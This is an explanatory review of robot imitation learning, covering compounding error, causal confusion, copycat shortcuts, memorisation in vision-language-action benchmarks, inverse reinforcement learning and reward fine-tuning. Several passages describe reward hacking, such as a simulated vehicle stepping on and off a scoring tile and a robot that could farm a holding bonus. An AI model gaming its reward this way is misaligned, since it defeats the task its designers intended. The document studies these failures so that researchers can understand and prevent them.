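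According to the theory, this is enough to avoid exponential error growth if the expert can recover from small disturbances and both the dynamics and the policies are smooth. The pushes automatically move the system in the directions where it is most sensitive to wrong actions, which is where the imitator most needs guidance. In simulation, sufficiently large pushes worked about as well as DAgger on a running robot and were more reliable than DAgger on a humanoid.

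Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection, and the robot never has to act on a half-trained policy. A person could record the demonstrations by steering a robot arm remotely while software shakes it slightly. But a small push that is easy to correct in mid-air may break the glass when it touches the shelf.

### Why more of the same data may not help

Testing on held-out demonstrations reveals statistical overfitting, which more demonstrations usually reduce. But this test can miss compounding error, and its results can even improve while the policy acts worse. As Simchowitz and colleagues trained an imitator on their difficult system, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it strayed further from the expert's path when it acted. Random actions kept the system closer to that path than any learned policy did, because the system was stable and random pushes tended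 to cancel out.

More demonstrations of the same kind reduce the initial error. On the two machines, however, the error grows by 15% per step, so halving the initial error delays the failure by only about five steps. The extra recordings improve the policy where $x = 0$ but do not determine how it reacts elsewhere.

Whether new demonstrations are "the same kind" depends on which states they cover, not on who recorded them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning keeps errors from growing exponentially if the expert's own runs are spread widely enough and the expert reliably corrects deviations. A slightly unsteady demonstrator who always recovers may therefore be more useful than a perfectly steady one.

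An engineer can check whether the demonstrations lack recoveries by starting the robot a centimetre or two off the demonstrated path. If the robot drifts further away despite a low error on held-out demonstrations, the training data probably needs recordings of corrections. If it fails on the path itself after someone changes the tablecloth, the cause is more likely causal confusion or a memorised movement, which these recordings may not fix.

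## What do imitating robots learn in place of the task?

An imitating robot learns whatever best predicts the demonstrator's next action, which may have little to do with the task. It may brake because a dashboard light is on, repeat its last movement, or reach for the place where an object stood in the demonstrations. Such shortcuts can predict held-out demonstrations very well, so the usual tests don't reveal them. They fail when the robot's own behaviour or a change in the scene breaks the link between the cue and the right action. Several large robot models that score over 90% on a standard simulated test almost always fail when two objects swap places.

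### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion, which means relying on a feature that predicts the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a car with a brake light on its dashboard. One receives the whole camera image, and the other receives the image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car brakes.

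Training can lead a policy to rely on the light because doing so produces fewer errors than looking for pedestrians. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 video frames, including ten periods of braking, each 20 frames long, and the light follows the brake by one frame. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes two errors per period, one when braking starts and one when it ends, for an error rate of 0.2%. A policy that looks for pedestrians but misreads 1% of the images has an error rate of 1%. The light policy also makes fewer errors on held-out recordings from the same driver. But on the road, the light starts off and comes on only after the car brakes, so the light policy never brakes.

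The driver brakes in 190 of the 200 frames in which the light is on, so

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 95\%.$$

Now suppose that someone switches the light on at random moments and watches the driver, who ignores it. The driver still brakes in 2% of frames, so

$$P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 2\%,$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the light instead of merely observing it. The two probabilities differ because the driver's previous action affects both the light and the next action. When the robot drives, its own previous action controls the light, which then says nothing about pedestrians.

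Extra input can therefore make a robot worse by giving it another shortcut. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, comparing two imitators with the same architecture and demonstrations. The first received the normal observations. The second also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. Both had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but the second needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the first, or never did. In Pong, the second predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

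The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions improved the predictions and worsened the driving:

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

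The number of collisions varied a lot, so that difference alone would be weak evidence, but all three driving measures point the same way.

### Finding the cause by experiment

Recordings alone generally can't show whether the driver responded to the light or the pedestrian, because the two usually appear together. De Haan's remedy is to test the possibilities.

If an observation has $n$ features, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. A single network learns a policy for each set:

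$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi([x \odot G,\; G]).$$

$G$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones. Multiplying the observation $x$ by $G$, entry by entry, hides the features marked 0. Training picks $G$ at random, so the network learns to act with different features hidden, such as the light or the pedestrian.

The robot then runs with one choice of $G$ at a time and records the return. A linear regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers it, and later runs favour the sets with the highest estimated return. The search is manageable because the regression needs only 30 weights for 30 features, even though those features have over a billion possible sets. In the two control tasks, the method identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs.

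In place of the reward, an expert can say what they would do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. On the control tasks, this approach took far fewer expert answers than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on one task. This approach didn't work on the Atari games.

Both versions need features that separate causes from irrelevant cues. When the researchers deliberately mixed the features of one task, performance fell. Camera images don't come with separate features, so another network has to extract them first. The reward version also needs a reward, which imitation was supposed to avoid. And the robot has to act on wrong policies to find out that they are wrong, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a street with pedestrians.

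### Repeating the last action

A single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, so engineers often give a policy several recent images. But these also show what the robot has just been doing. Demonstrators mostly continue their current action, so a policy can predict their next action very well by repeating the last one.

A robot trained by imitation can learn to repeat the demonstrator's last action instead of learning the task, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 100 frames, then drives for 100. A policy that repeats the driver's last action makes only one error on this recording, when the light turns green, but on the road it never sets off because its own last action was always to wait.

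To test whether imitators copy their own previous actions, researchers trained a separate network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine. On all six simulated control tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was about 3 times smaller for a running robot and 38 times smaller for a humanoid. The more predictable imitators also tended to perform worse, and some running robots never started moving. This is good evidence of copying but not quite proof, because a robot that has failed for another reason and is lying on the ground is also easy to predict.

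Their remedy uses two networks with opposing aims. An encoder $E$ turns the recent observations into a summary $e_t$, from which a decoder $F$ predicts the action $a_t$. An adversary $D$ tries to work out the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the summary and the current action. Leaving out one term, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(F(e_t), a_t) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D(e_t, a_t),\, a_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ sets the weight on deceiving the adversary. Training adjusts $E$ and $F$ to make this quantity small, and $D$ to make it large. The encoder therefore has to help the decoder and hinder the adversary.

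The adversary receives the current action because hiding everything about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the current one. While the car waits at the red light, both actions are "brake". The adversary can predict the previous action from the current one, so hiding it from the adversary doesn't improve the encoder's objective. When the light turns green, the current action is "drive" but the previous one was "brake". The objective rewards hiding the previous action only when the two differ, which is also when copying fails. The omitted term adds noise to the summary and penalises unnecessary information in it.

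Wen and colleagues report significant improvements on simulated tasks. Their remedy needs only recordings, unlike de Haan's, but the engineer must already know which cue is misleading. For example, hiding the previous action wouldn't stop a kitchen robot from relying on the tablecloth.

### The same start with a new destination

Ordinary driving recordings are a poor test for copying because a car's first second of movement often reveals where it is going. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) therefore kept the first second of each recording but added new destinations, such as a left turn where the original driver went straight. This turned 3,888 real traffic scenes into 9,096 test cases. They used simulation to test a planner trained by imitation to predict six possible paths.

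| Outcome | Original destinations, most probable path | New destinations, most probable path | New destinations, path ending nearest the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 51.0% | 20.6% | 30.8% |
| Collided | 12.2% | 13.8% | 15.6% |
| Left the road | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| "Stuck" | 32.7% | 61.3% | 44.7% |

The fall from 51.0% to 20.6% exaggerates the copycat problem. The planner normally follows its most probable path whatever the destination, so it could not respond to a new one. The paper calls this comparison unfair, so it also tests a version that picks the path ending nearest the goal. That version reached 30.8% of the new destinations. The paper gives no matching figure for the original destinations, so it's unclear how much of the remaining failure is due to copying.

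The label "stuck" is also misleading. It covers every run in which the car did not arrive, crash or leave the road, so a car that drove safely to the wrong place counts as stuck.

### Does lower held-out error mean a better robot?

Held-out error is a poor guide to which of two policies will do better on a robot. The driving and Pong results show this in simulation, and *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) found the same with four kinds of imitation policy on a low-cost real arm. Ranking the four by held-out error reversed their ranking by success. Training runs that differed only in their random seed had almost identical held-out errors but different success rates. Averaging the network's weights over training changed performance on the arm without changing the held-out error. For policies that generate their actions from random noise, the loss moved in the wrong direction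 during training.

Held-out error can still show whether a network is learning from its data. For every model, it fell as the number of demonstrations grew, with diminishing returns. But an engineer who uses it to choose between policies may pick the worst one. One study of one cheap arm can't show how often this happens, but trying each candidate on the robot a few dozen times takes little effort compared with collecting the demonstrations.

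### Swapped objects and nonsense instructions

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers train it mostly on demonstrations, usually starting from a vision-language model. Its broad knowledge of images and language might protect it from shortcuts like relying on the brake light.

Many teams test VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the training tasks with almost invisible changes to the objects' positions, so a model can score over 90% by memorising movements. Their benchmark, also called LIBERO-PRO, changes one aspect of a task at a time. They tested OpenVLA, an open-source model, and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and the newer π0.5.

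The next table averages the benchmark's published scores over its four groups of tasks. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) reproduce these scores in *RageVLA*.

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objects' appearance | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| The wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| The surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| The objects' positions | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| The task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

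The paper's abstract describes performance as collapsing "to 0.0%", but this isn't true of every change or every model. With the objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded on 38% of attempts in one group of tasks and on 8% to 20% in the others. The high scores in the first two rows are weaker evidence that the models learned the task than they seem. A robot that replays a memorised movement can succeed when the bottle is a different colour or the instruction is worded differently, because the correct movement hasn't changed.

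Individual runs show this kind of replay. A model told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket picked up the tin of soup that had replaced the bottle. When nothing replaced the bottle, the model closed the robot's gripper on air. It also carried out the original task when the instruction was the nonsense string "fdsgfdsgsd". A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when told to do both in one instruction.

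A robot may learn to ignore instructions if each training scene always comes with the same one. The instruction then adds no information that the image lacks, so a policy can fit the demonstrations perfectly without using it.

### The test that gave the wrong instruction

The zeros for changed tasks are partly due to a software error. LIBERO-PRO stores the new instruction inside each task's file, but the released test code reads the instruction from the file's name, which still describes the old task. For example, a robot might be told to pick up the soup when only picking up the tomato sauce counts as success, so it would score zero even if it followed the instruction perfectly.

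*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the error. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent re-evaluation of π0.5 from a public discussion of the code. With the correct instructions, π0.5's average success rate on changed tasks was 26%, compared with 1% on the leaderboard. These figures haven't been peer reviewed, and Singh and Kanjilal couldn't determine which instructions each model on the leaderboard had received.

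The error doesn't fully explain the models' failures. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tested one group of changed tasks with a simple program that used the correct instruction and the objects' exact positions. The program succeeded on 90 of 100 attempts, so the tasks were possible, but π0.5 succeeded on only 11%. The error also doesn't affect the position results, because those tests keep the original instruction.

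The rewording results also need care, because the error could have kept the new wording from reaching the model. In the re-evaluation, however, π0.5 still scored 96% on instructions that really were reworded.

### Camera, lighting and starting pose

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven other kinds of change and built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. They then trained OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, on over 20,000 further successful runs in altered scenes. The table gives success rates on the benchmark before and after this training, with π0 for comparison.

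| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or direction | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout of objects | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |

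On the original LIBERO tasks, π0 scored 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT 97.6%. Some of the paper's changes to these tasks are large, although it calls them modest. The camera can move up to 75° around the scene or to twice its original distance. A robot that fails after such a change may be failing only because the view is unfamiliar.

The layout score combines the effects of two changes. Adding irrelevant objects barely affected half of the models, but moving the target object caused a large drop. These models could evidently ignore the added objects but still reached for a memorized location.

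On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well without the instruction as with it. When researchers changed the target object and updated the instruction to match, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot often went for the original object. These results support LIBERO-PRO's central claim without relying on its faulty task test.

*GenPA* (2026) and *ELMO* (2026) both report that the released instructions for 8,493 LIBERO-Plus tasks end with stray technical text about the alteration, and both remove it before testing. The text's effect on other models' scores isn't clear, since comparisons with published results also involve different settings. It may be small for models that largely ignore the instruction.

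### Learning movements first and language second

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, try to fix the neglect of language by changing the order of training. A demonstration contains hundreds of images and actions but only one instruction, so a new action network quickly learns to act from the images alone. Their method divides the policy into two factors:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\;\mathcal{L}(\ell \mid v, a).$$

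The first factor gives the probability of an action $a$ from the image $v$ alone. The second gives the probability of the instruction $\ell$ given both the action and the image. Suppose a robot faces a tin of soup and a bottle of sauce, and demonstrators have reached for each equally often. The first factor is then 50% for each movement. The instruction "pick up the sauce" is much more likely to accompany reaching for the bottle, so the second factor determines that the robot should reach for the bottle.

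In practice, the action network first trains without language, then the whole model trains with it. The idea is that a network already trained to produce movements will rely less on shortcuts when instructions are added, and will do less damage to the language model it connects to. But language can select only among movements that are possible under what the first stage learned. If every demonstration with that tin and bottle reaches for the tin, the first stage already rules out reaching for the bottle.

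The clearest evidence comes from simulated pick-and-place tasks, where Xu and colleagues compared the same architecture with and without the first stage. Adding that stage raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, and from 34% to 58% when the surroundings were also unfamiliar.

Their LIBERO-PRO result is less convincing. They report average success of 27% on position and task changes, compared with 11% for π0.5. But their scores for π0.5 are identical to the leaderboard's, so the faulty instructions may have lowered them. With the re-evaluated task scores, π0.5 averages about 23%, which removes most of the gap.

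### Does varied training remove the shortcut?

Training on altered scenes could teach a robot to find objects or just give it more scenes to memorise. The LIBERO-Plus results are consistent with a good deal of memorisation. After the extra training, success rose by 37 points with a moved camera but by only 9 from a new starting pose. A moved camera changes the image but not the correct movement, so a robot can improve by recognising the old scene from more angles and replaying the old movement. Replaying it doesn't work from a new starting pose, which requires a different movement.

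Singh and Kanjilal vary the demonstrations in a way that makes replay useless. Their system, RageVLA, trains on runs in which the objects stand almost anywhere on the table. To create one, they move an object and shift the robot's movement with it:

$$\tilde T_{\text{gripper}} = \tilde T_{\text{object}}\, T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\, T_{\text{gripper}}.$$

Each $T$ is a position and orientation, and the tilde marks the new version. If the demonstrator gripped a bottle 2 cm below its cap, the robot grips it at the same point in the new movement, wherever the bottle now stands. A simulator then keeps only the runs that succeed. RageVLA also receives a list of the objects and their positions from a separate vision network.

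RageVLA was tested for whether it uses the list of object positions it receives by assigning each object's position to a different object while leaving the camera images correct. A memorised movement should still work in LIBERO's original layouts, but success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the robot was acting on the positions it received. When the target was moved 28 cm along one axis, RageVLA still succeeded on 86.5% of attempts, compared with 10.5% for π0.5.

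Memorising every layout would also be impossible. If the target and its destination can each be anywhere on a 60 cm square, and we divide the square into 2 cm cells, there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 combinations. RageVLA had about 1,020 training runs per task, enough to cover roughly one in 800. It must have learned some general relation between positions and movements, at least within LIBERO.

RageVLA scored 72% overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53% for π0.5. On changed tasks it averaged 52%, double the 26% from the re-evaluation of π0.5. But it did worse than π0.5 when objects changed appearance (72% against 96% on average), the one aspect its training didn't vary. RageVLA has to recognise an object to find it, which a robot that replays a movement doesn't need to do.

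Varied training can therefore remove a shortcut, but probably only if the variation changes the correct *action* and not just the image. It also has to cover the right aspect of the scene. The evidence for RageVLA comes from its developers at the company ragento.ai, who used one training seed and tested only in simulation. Its vision network recognises only LIBERO's objects and learned from the simulator's exact labels. RageVLA and π0.5 differ in both training data and design, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. A stronger test would be to leave one kind of change out of training and check whether the robot could cope with it.

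### Which failures are dangerous?

The best evidence here from real robots is Xu's comparison of APT with π0.5, after 30 further demonstrations of each task.

| Real-robot test | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar objects | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick and place, unfamiliar objects, including tests with new containers or surroundings | 36 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| Target in clutter, all tests | 43 of 80 | 60 of 80 |

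The difference in the middle row is 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 46, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. Both models did well on familiar objects. These results suggest that simulated scores near zero exaggerate how badly a VLA will do on ordinary requests, but also that memorisation happens outside LIBERO.

Some of the robots' failures would be more dangerous than others outside a laboratory. Sometimes π0.5 hesitated or failed to pick anything up, which wastes time but is usually harmless. It also grasped the wrong object, mistook an aubergine for grapes, or pushed the target away. Given two jobs in one instruction, it tried to put everything into the storage box and never moved on to the second job. These errors are minor with toy vegetables, but they could hurt someone if the robot were handling medicines or a pan of hot oil. The success rates don't distinguish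 them from harmless failures.

The simulated tests LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus also don't score harm, so a model with 0% success could be safe or dangerous. A gripper that closes on air does no damage on an empty table, but it could injure someone whose hand is where the bottle used to be. A robot that acts on a nonsense instruction like "fdsgfdsgsd" may also start moving when the person giving the instruction doesn't expect it.

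The driving benchmark counts some dangerous outcomes separately. When cars took the most probable path, changing the destination caused about 304 more failures per 1,000 runs, of which 286 were "stuck" and only 18 were collisions or departures from the road. Choosing the path nearest the goal got more cars to their destinations but raised the share that crashed or left the road from 18% to 24%, an increase that the completion rate alone would not show.

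The same shortcut can also be harmless in one situation and deadly in another. A car that repeats its last action will stay stopped when the light turns green and hold up the traffic behind it. If a pedestrian steps out while it is moving, it will keep driving and could hit them.

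## Does combining demonstrations with rewards remove either failure?

Demonstrations and rewards can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses, but no combination researchers have tried removes both failures. A reward inferred from demonstrations is still a proxy, and often an ambiguous one. Training an imitator further with a reward prevents much of the compounding error, because the robot practises in states it reaches itself, but also gives the robot a reward to hack.

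### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's choices, and the robot then trains to maximise it. Nobody has to write the reward by hand, and the robot can practise in states the demonstrator never reached, which should keep small copying errors from growing.

Many rewards explain the same choices. Suppose a person crossing a room takes a detour to avoid breaking a vase, and the detour carries a penalty of 2 points for time and effort. Any penalty above 2 for breaking the vase would explain this, so 3 and 1,000 both fit perfectly. But in another room, where the detour's penalty is 50, a robot with a vase penalty of 3 breaks the vase, while one with a vase penalty of 1,000 takes the detour.

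More demonstrations in the first room won't show how large the penalty for breaking the vase is, but one in the second room would narrow the range. If the person takes the long detour there, the penalty is above 50, and if they break the vase, it is between 2 and 50. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work that reduces the ambiguity by combining observations from several environments in this way. But to learn that the penalty is above 1,000, the algorithm would need a demonstration in which someone accepts a loss of 1,000 to avoid breaking the vase.

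Skalse and Abate also point out that the inferred reward needs to match the demonstrator's real aims if the robot will use it somewhere new, but not if the goal is only to copy the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Small errors about the demonstrator

People make mistakes, so algorithms usually assume that the demonstrator is good but not perfect. They often model the person as choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the best return available after that action and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good actions.

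In principle, the person's mistakes then reveal the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and a penalty of $p$, the person in the first room breaks the vase with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,p-2}}.$$

That is 27% of the time for a penalty of 3, about once in 3,000 for a penalty of 10, and about once in 66 million for a penalty of 20, so no realistic number of demonstrations could distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 1,000.

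With unlimited demonstrations and an exactly correct model of the demonstrator, this method recovers a reward that ranks every policy correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also by Skalse and Abate, proves that if the model is even slightly wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor or about how actions change the environment, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

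The toy kitchen shows how a wrong discount factor can do this. Potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only if it uses the right $\gamma$. Suppose the algorithm assumes 0.90 when the right value is 0.91. It might infer the household's reward plus a shaping reward with a potential of 1,000 for a clear counter. This adds 900 points for tidying, −100 for each step spent waiting at a clear counter, and −1,000 for unpacking. With $\gamma = 0.90$, the additions cancel if the robot tidies and then waits, so that policy is still worth 8 points. With $\gamma = 0.91$, the waiting penalties outweigh the tidying bonus by 111 points, so the same policy is worth −102. A robot that maximises this reward would leave the counter cluttered, even though the demonstrator tidied it every time.

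An algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000. The paper acknowledges that limiting the candidate rewards might avoid some of these problems, provided the true reward is still among them. Misjudging $\beta$ is also harmless in theory, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

The paper proves a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose a person prefers one shelf to another by 0.01 points, so with $\beta = 1$ they choose it 50.25% of the time. Even after 40,000 observed choices, the other shelf could easily look better by chance. This mistake would do little harm, but the paper's measure of distance ignores the scale of rewards, so the mistake counts as a complete reversal. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that inferred rewards usually fail badly.

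### Using the demonstrator's caution

How carefully people act can show how bad they think an accident would be. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) tested this in a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. At each step, the player chooses a direction and a level of carefulness $c$. The move goes as intended with probability $1 - 2^{-c}$ and otherwise in a random direction. Higher levels of carefulness carry larger penalties.

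A simplified calculation of our own shows why this is so informative. Suppose that each level costs 1 point, that a slip leads over the cliff one time in four, and that a fall costs $D$. Ignoring later steps, the expected cost of a move is

$$c + 2^{-c}\,\frac{D}{4}.$$

Going from level $c-1$ to level $c$ saves $2^{-c}D/4$, so it is worthwhile only if $D$ is above $2^{c+2}$. A player who stops at level 5 must think the penalty for a fall is between 128 and 256 points, while one who chooses level 8 must think it is between 1,024 and 2,048. The player's choice of carefulness level gives both a lower and an upper limit on the penalty, whereas the detour around the vase gave only a lower limit.

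Hanslope and Aitchison's method correctly inferred how severe the penalty for falling was from 100 runs by a simulated expert. Ten runs by one of the researchers were also enough to show that the penalty was severe, although the inferred rewards varied considerably. A standard method that ignored carefulness greatly underestimated the penalty, even with 10,000 runs in a simpler version of the grid.

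In this experiment, players set their carefulness by holding down a key. A robot would have to infer it, perhaps from how slowly the person moves, but people also slow down for work that is difficult but harmless, such as threading a needle. A demonstrator who hasn't noticed a danger also gives no signal of it.

### Learning what not to do

It is often easy to write a reward for the main task but hard to list everything the robot must avoid. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) therefore keeps a simple reward and learns only the constraints from demonstrations. In its example, a traveller earns reward for reaching a goal quickly. The quickest route crosses a bridge with a lion on it, but the simulator has no lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes a longer route, so the algorithm infers that the shorter one must violate a constraint.

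The method assumes that an expert never follows a path that breaks a constraint, and follows any other path $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$, where $r(\tau)$ is the return from the simple reward. A network learns which actions the constraints permit. Training alternates between updating this network and finding a policy that earns a high reward without taking forbidden actions. After each update, the network scores the expert's actions as more permissible and the current policy's actions as less so. An extra term favours using few constraints.

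Anwar and colleagues tested whether combining demonstrations with rewards prevents reward hacking in LapGridWorld, where a simulated vehicle should drive clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. Stepping off a marked tile and back on earns 3 points every two steps, which is more than driving laps earns unless at least half the tiles are marked. Training on the reward alone produced a policy that repeatedly stepped on and off one tile. When the vehicle also learned constraints from an expert who drove laps, it performed as well as the expert.

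Demonstrations did remove a reward hack here. An adapted imitation method worked equally well in this experiment, but its constraints failed when Anwar and colleagues transferred them to other simulated robots. The team took constraints from a four-legged robot that had learned to stay out of one region and applied them to a simpler robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs. With Anwar and colleagues' own constraints, both robots reached expert-level performance. With the imitation method's constraints, they also stayed out of the region but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraints. The imitation method had probably forbidden many harmless actions that the first expert hadn't taken, which is another way to overfit to demonstrations.

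Absolute constraints also remove the need to decide how bad a broken vase is. If the robot concludes that it must never break one, it will take the detour whether it loses 2 points or 50 by doing so. This is sensible for injuries but can be overcautious for vases. The method also needs a suitable reward for the main task, and its derivation assumes that actions have predictable results. It can't learn about a danger that the demonstrator never had a reason to go near, so a new task may lead the robot straight into it.

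### Imitation first, reward second

Engineers now often train a vision-language-action model (VLA) on demonstrations and then let it practise for a reward. The demonstrations make an all-or-nothing reward easier to learn from. The practice helps with covariate shift, because a robot that misses a grasp can learn which next move still leads to success.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares reward training with further imitation, using OpenVLA in a simulated pick-and-place task. The model first learned from 140 demonstrations of the task. One version then trained with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it correctly. Other versions learned from up to 64,000 demonstrations, but the benefit levelled off at about 16,000.

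The reward-trained policy did about as well as the best imitator in familiar conditions and 42.6% better with unfamiliar objects and tables. It had no clear advantage when only the appearance of the scene changed. Its advantage was largest when the robot or the objects started in new positions, or when an object moved during the attempt. After a failed grasp, the imitator carried on as if it were holding the object, while the reward-trained policy tried again. The reward-trained policy had also practised in a larger part of the workspace and with more gripper orientations.

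A motion-planning program produced the demonstrations used for the comparison, and Liu and colleagues suggest that these probably contained no failed grasps. Demonstrations of recoveries from failed grasps might therefore have narrowed the gap. The experiments also covered only one type of task, in simulation. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of online reward training requires significantly more resources than imitation.

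The reward is still a proxy. If the robot could collect the small bonus for holding an object at every step, holding it for more than ten steps would earn more than putting it down. Success checks also usually ignore what happens along the way, such as the robot knocking over a glass.

Some teams replace the simulator with a learned model of how the world responds to the robot's actions. *VLA-RFT* (2025) reports better results than imitation after only 400 steps of training this way. Practice in a learned model takes fewer resources, but the policy may exploit errors in the model as well as in the reward.

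### Which shortcuts survive practice?

Reward training can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut fails during training. The car that relies on its brake light will hit something the first time it practises near an obstacle, and a penalty for collisions will weaken its reliance on the light. But if a kitchen robot relies on the tablecloth and practises with the same tablecloth every day, the shortcut keeps earning full reward. A memorised movement also keeps earning full reward if the objects never change places.

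This may be why Liu and colleagues found a large benefit for new positions but little for visual changes. They varied the objects' positions during training, so replaying one movement would often have failed. The policy also trained with 16 tables, but not with the new kinds of image disturbance used in the tests.

Newer results on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, the benchmarks that alter familiar tasks, vary widely. *CaPtain* (2026) trains a model to control a robot by writing code, first from demonstrations and then with a reward. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trains a planning model in the same two stages, while a fixed VLA carries out the movements. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* and *HarnessPAI* (2026) use only imitation, but they train on new demonstrations in changed scenes.

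| Work | Added training | Test | Gain in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CaPtain* | Reward | LIBERO-PRO, three groups of tasks | 19.0 |
| *CaPtain* | Reward | LIBERO-Plus | 17.6 |
| *AgenticRoboRL* | Reward | LIBERO-Plus | about 5.5 |
| *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* | Demonstrations in rearranged scenes | LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions | 23 |
| *HarnessPAI* | Demonstrations of the altered tasks | LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions and new tasks | 38.8 |

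These figures don't show whether rewards or demonstrations work better, since the models and tests differ. The last figure also comes from a favorable setup, because *HarnessPAI* trained on the altered tasks themselves, tested on new random variations of them, and reported the best result from each training run. *CaPtain* also notes that RIPT-VLA, an earlier reward-trained VLA, did no better on LIBERO-Plus than the model it started from.

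A policy that succeeds more often after reward training may still have lost some of its old abilities. In *AgenticRoboRL*, reward training fixed 1,547 test cases that had failed after imitation, but 999 that had succeeded now failed. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

The imitation results in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* show which demonstrations help. The team first examined 381 runs of π0.5 on altered tasks and found that 69% followed a familiar behaviour. The policy could follow an object that had moved by 10 cm, so it wasn't just repeating fixed movements. But if two objects swapped places and then moved slightly, it followed the one now in the target's old place.

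To correct this, the team added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement because the scene had changed. Success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, with the same total number of demonstrations, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. In one early simulated version, the original and rearranged scenes looked too similar for the policy to select the right movement, and its success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

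### Reward training without robot demonstrations

Tang, Zhang and colleagues used no demonstrations in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, a preprint dated November 2026. They started from Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that already understands images and text. At each step, the model receives the camera images, reasons in writing, and chooses the gripper's next position. A conventional controller then moves the arm. The reward is 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise.

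The model makes several attempts at a task from the same starting state. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its credit is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Training makes everything the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely and everything in a failed attempt less likely. If all the attempts fail, there is nothing to learn from. The untrained model succeeded on about 2% of attempts at the easier tasks, so a group of 16 attempts, for example, would include a success about 28% of the time. For the longest tasks, where it succeeded on only 0.4%, this would happen about 6% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore began with the easier tasks, which raised success on the long ones to 39% before the model had practised any of them.

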